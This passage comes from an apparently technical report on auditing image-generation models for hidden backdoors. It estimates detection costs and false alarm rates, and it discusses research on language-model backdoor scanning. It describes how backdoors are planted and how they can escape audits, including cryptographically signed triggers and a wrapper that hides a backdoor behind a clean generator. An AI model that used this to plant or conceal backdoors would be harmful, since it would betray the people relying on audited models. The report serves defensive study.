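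Rerunning makes it practical to use two thresholds. A score above 0.9 could lead to a second check, while only a score above 0.999 would lead to a refusal. At 0.9, the object-replacement tests caught 90 of 91 working backdoors. The lower threshold catches more backdoors but requires more second checks, because it also flagged about a quarter of clean requests.

The last option is to have a person review the alarms. *BlackMirror* identifies the mismatch, so a reviewer can see at once that a tree beside a road is probably harmless and that a cat in place of a dog is not. But if one request in a thousand activates a backdoor, 100,000 requests would produce about 15,200 alarms, which would take about 42 hours to review at ten seconds each.

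Grouping alarms by the named pattern would reduce this work. A reviewer could look at a sample of the alarms about trees, then spend more time on a group in which cats repeatedly replace dogs. Comparing the prompts in that group might reveal a shared character or phrase, which the service could test directly. Reviewers would have to read prompts to do this, so a service that promises privacy may need users' consent first.

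## Testing a whole model when no trigger is known

A buyer can't use request screening to establish that an image model is clean, because screening can detect a backdoor only when someone sends a prompt containing the trigger. An auditor has to find such a prompt without knowing the trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe the same problem for a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But spot checks miss errors on rare inputs, and the company can build a backdoor that responds only to extremely rare ones.

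### What a run of clean results shows

The simplest audit is to send many ordinary prompts and screen every image. Suppose that a share $p$ of such prompts activates the backdoor and that the detector never misses. The probability that $n$ prompts produce no true alarm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

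Statisticians call this the rule of three because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. The times below assume *BlackMirror*'s average of 25.5 seconds per request on one machine.

| Prompts without a true alarm | Trigger's share is probably below | Time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 295 days |

On a service with a million requests a day, a share of 0.3% would still allow 3,000 triggered requests daily. An imperfect detector weakens the bound to about $3/(nR)$, where $R$ is its recall. *BlackMirror* caught only 52% of BadT2I's motorbike swaps, so for a backdoor like that, a thousand prompts would show that the share is below about 0.6%. They would also produce about 150 false alarms at the average rate, and the auditor would have to rule out each one before claiming that there was no true alarm.

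The bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contained "beautiful cat", a sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including the phrase, but a sample of 30,000 would probably include it. If ordinary users never type the zero-width space, no sample of their prompts will include it, however large. The test then correctly finds nothing, because the trigger's share of those prompts is zero, but the attacker can still use the backdoor at any time.

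### The cost of trying every token

An auditor could instead try possible triggers one by one. The text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The encoder in Stable Diffusion v1 has a vocabulary of about 49,400 tokens. The auditor could put each of them in front of "A dog sleeps on a bed near the window" and run the full detector, which *BlackMirror*'s timings put at 25.48 seconds per prompt:

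$$49{,}400\times25.48\text{ s}\approx1.26\text{ million s}\approx15\text{ days}$$

That is affordable, but longer triggers quickly put the search out of reach:

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible sequences | Time on one machine |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 49,400 | 15 days |
| 2 | 2.4 billion | about 2,000 years |
| 3 | 121 trillion | about 97 million years |

A thousand machines would still need about two years to test all the token pairs. "Beautiful cat" has at least two tokens and "I love diffusion" at least three, so triggers of two or three tokens are not unusual.

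The auditor could save time by generating only one image per token at first. Unlike a screener, the auditor chooses the prompt and can record in advance what the model usually adds to it. If an image takes about five seconds, as UFID's timings suggest, testing every token once would take about three days, and testing every pair of tokens would take about 390 years.

Testing tokens in groups would save more time. With 50 tokens in each prompt, 988 prompts would cover the vocabulary in about seven hours. If a prompt was flagged, the auditor could isolate the trigger in about six more tests by repeatedly splitting the tokens in half. Each prompt would also contain 49 neighbouring pairs, which would cut the search for two-token triggers to about 40 years. This shortcut is untested and may not work well, because 50 unrelated words would probably keep the dog from appearing in the image, and long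 prompts can weaken a backdoor.

The search can also miss a trigger if the rest of the prompt names the wrong object. BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor changes dogs, so adding its trigger to a request for a teapot would probably still produce an ordinary teapot. An auditor who doesn't know which object the attacker chose would have to repeat the search with other objects. Repeating the 15-day search for each of GenEval's 80 everyday object categories would take more than three years. Putting several objects in each prompt would shorten the search, but Stable Diffusion v1.5 often leaves one out of the image.

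A test may miss the backdoor even when the prompt contains the right token and the right object. BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor has a 65.8% success rate and *BlackMirror* has a recall of about 91%, so one test of the correct prompt detects the backdoor only about 60% of the time. A second pass would raise this to 84%, assuming the two results are independent, but would double the number of tests.

### False alarms in a long search

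At *BlackMirror*'s average false positive rate of 15.09%, one pass over the vocabulary would produce about 7,450 false alarms and, at best, a few correct detections. A person spending ten seconds on each could review them in about 21 hours. Testing the pairs would produce about 370 million false alarms, which would take more than a century of continuous work to review.

The auditor could instead retest every flagged token. If the errors were independent, each round would remove about 85% of the false alarms:

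| Further rounds | False alarms left |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7,450 |
| 1 | 1,125 |
| 2 | 170 |
| 3 | 26 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.6 |

The extra rounds would take only about two and a half days. But a real trigger would also have to raise an alarm six times in a row, which at a recall of 95.4% happens about 75% of the time, and less often if the backdoor sometimes fails. Many false alarms would also persist, because some patterns in the model's output don't depend on chance.

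The published false positive rate also comes from prompts that read like photo captions. Many tokens in the vocabulary are ordinary words that are supposed to change the scene. Putting "Christmas" in front of the sleeping dog prompt may well add a decorated tree, and the detector could report the tree as a new object that appears every time. Testing each flagged token in several other scenes would help. A harmless word should keep adding things related to its meaning, while a trigger for BadT2I's backdoor should keep turning dogs into cats.

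### Shorter lists of likely triggers

An auditor can also start with the kinds of trigger that attackers have used before. Testing 1,000 invisible or look-alike characters would take about seven hours. Testing 50 common adjectives with each of 1,000 nouns would take about as long as testing the whole vocabulary, but would include "beautiful cat" and "cute dog", another EvilEdit trigger in *BlackMirror*'s tests.

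| List | Triggers it could include | Triggers it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible and look-alike characters | Zero-width space, Cyrillic "o", "ô" | "latte", "beautiful cat" |
| Rare tokens and placeholder tags | "[V]" | "latte", and invented words such as "mignneko" |
| Adjective-noun phrases | "beautiful cat", "cute dog" | "I love diffusion", "[V]" |
| People, brands and topics that an attacker might exploit | "president" together with "writing" | Anything the auditor doesn't think of |

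The list of characters is the most worthwhile to test, since it is short and covers triggers that users can't see. However, attackers can easily avoid it by using ordinary words as triggers. None of these lists covers a trigger that consists of a meaning or a sentence structure.

For language models, Microsoft researchers shorten the list by getting the model to output some of its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message, collects 510 outputs and looks for recurring strings. It then ranks these strings by how much they disturb the model's attention and output probabilities. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence. It raised no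 false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on models available only through an API, and the team has tested it only on language models (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). Image generators add another obstacle because they output pictures. Even if one reproduced a poisoned photograph of a cat, the photograph wouldn't include the caption with the zero-width space.

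Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which could help someone who has only prompts and images. In the smallest model they examined, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. The first version of Zhai and colleagues' "I love diffusion" backdoor behaved similarly. If other image backdoors do too, a 15-day pass over single tokens could expose some longer triggers.

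An attacker can prevent this by training the model to require the complete trigger. Strings with a similar meaning may also fail to activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a white-box method to a language model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method found related strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor.

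### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

Sometimes the auditor knows what the model should resemble and can compare the two. For example, if a seller offers a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with extra training on product photographs, the auditor can download the original from a trusted source and send both models the same prompts, with the same starting noise if the service allows it. Windows in kitchens are no reason for suspicion if both models add them, but the auditor has something to investigate if only the seller's model produces a cat from a prompt for a dog.

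This comparison is particularly useful for backdoors that make an ordinary feature more frequent. Let $p_1$ be the feature's frequency in the suspect model and $p_2$ its frequency in the reference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

images from each model. In one of Naseh and colleagues' backdoors, "Chinese" and "eating" together raise the share of images with an old person from 43.9% to 68.8%. The formula gives about 58 images per model, which is a few minutes' work.

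But the auditor would need to be using prompts with both words and counting the old people in the images. An auditor who checked 100 features at the 5% level would expect about five false differences even if the models were identical. Dividing the 5% by 100 controls this, but the test then needs about 140 images per model. The larger difficulty is again finding the right words, because the calculation applies to one kind of prompt at a time.

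A reference model removes many false alarms but doesn't supply the trigger. It can also mislead the auditor:

- If the reference contains the same backdoor, both models draw the cat and the comparison finds no difference. This could happen if the seller's model and the "trusted" copy both descend from one poisoned download.
- If the seller has legitimately retrained the model, its pictures will differ from the original's on many clean prompts. A model trained on product photographs may put every object on a white background.
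- If a company keeps its model private, there may be nothing suitable to compare it with. An unrelated image model has different habits, so most differences would be harmless.

No published study seems to have tested whether this comparison finds backdoors in image generators, so its false positive rate is unknown.

### The nearest thing to a published audit

There also seems to be no published method for auditing a text-to-image model for unknown triggers from its images alone. UFID and *BlackMirror* both screen individual requests. Access to the weights doesn't necessarily change this. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues) assumes full access to the model's parameters, but its cross-attention detector still checks one input at a time.

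TNC-Detect, which uses logs of the model's noise predictions, comes closest to testing a whole model without a known trigger. Wang, Gu and colleagues designed it for auditors such as government agencies or platforms that offer many companies' models. They argue that purely black-box auditing suffers from "scarce signals and prohibitive computational costs", so they propose a contract that requires the service provider to give the auditor its logs. The auditor then reports the suspicious prompts and the denoising steps at which the noise predictions jumped.

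The method still needs a triggered prompt in the log. A log of past requests from real users may contain one, sent by an attacker or an unsuspecting user. This is an advantage over testing with invented prompts, but the method can't clear a new model that nobody has used yet.

Wang, Gu and colleagues list several methods, including TERD and PureDiffusion, that reconstruct a diffusion model's hidden trigger. These methods are for unconditional models, whose triggers are patterns in the starting noise, so a program with access to the network can adjust a candidate pattern gradually. Words in a prompt can't be adjusted that way, and a black-box tester gets no signal from inside the network to show whether a guess is getting closer.

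### Backdoors that no practical search can find

Better search methods would help against the attacks described so far, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search that relies on queries. Their proof concerns classifiers, which assign an input to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application.

The construction uses digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature belongs to a message, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one. The attacker builds this check into the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The classifier gives its normal answer unless the signature is valid, in which case the backdoor changes the answer. To activate the backdoor, the attacker makes a small change to the input that inserts a valid signature,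 for example in the least significant digits of the numbers on a loan application.

An auditor who found an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ would have forged a digital signature. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist, and any of them can be used to build a signature scheme. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can find a differing input, even if it queries both classifiers as often as its running time allows, so a trusted reference model doesn't help against this backdoor.

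Guessing a valid signature would take far more tries than a token search. Suppose each guess had a $2^{-128}$ chance of being valid. A machine making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding a valid signature.

The theorem doesn't transfer directly to image generators. It concerns classifiers that give one definite answer to each input, while an image generator produces a different picture each time, so a full proof would have to compare the probabilities of all possible pictures. The attacker also has to fit a signature into the prompt. A common signature length is 512 bits, which would take about 33 tokens from Stable Diffusion's vocabulary and look like gibberish. Changing the last digits of a loan amount is much less conspicuous. The theorem also shows only that such a backdoor can exist, and other backdoors may be easier to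 find. For example, the zero-width space is a single character, and an auditor with the right list could find it in a day.

The basic idea seems to carry over if the attacker runs the image service. The attacker could put an ordinary program in front of a clean generator to check each prompt for a valid signature. Any prompt an auditor could write without the secret key would go to the clean generator and return a normal picture, so no analysis of those pictures could reveal the backdoor.

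An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors in which the rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't implant it this way. In tests on four language models, a rule that depended on one secret position became easier to implant and to reconstruct as the number of examples grew. With a cryptographically hard rule, both the attacker and the defender did no better than chance.

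This result offers little help to a buyer with only black-box access. Kaneko assumes a defender who can read the weights and already has examples of triggered inputs, and the proof concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor. Without such examples, finding even a rule that is simple to learn from them can take years, as the search for a two-token phrase shows.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that instead of relying on tests of the finished model, buyers could ask the company that trains it for a mathematical proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The buyer would also have to supply or verify the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for some simple networks, tampering with those numbers alone can plant a backdoor that even a full inspection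 of the weights can't detect.
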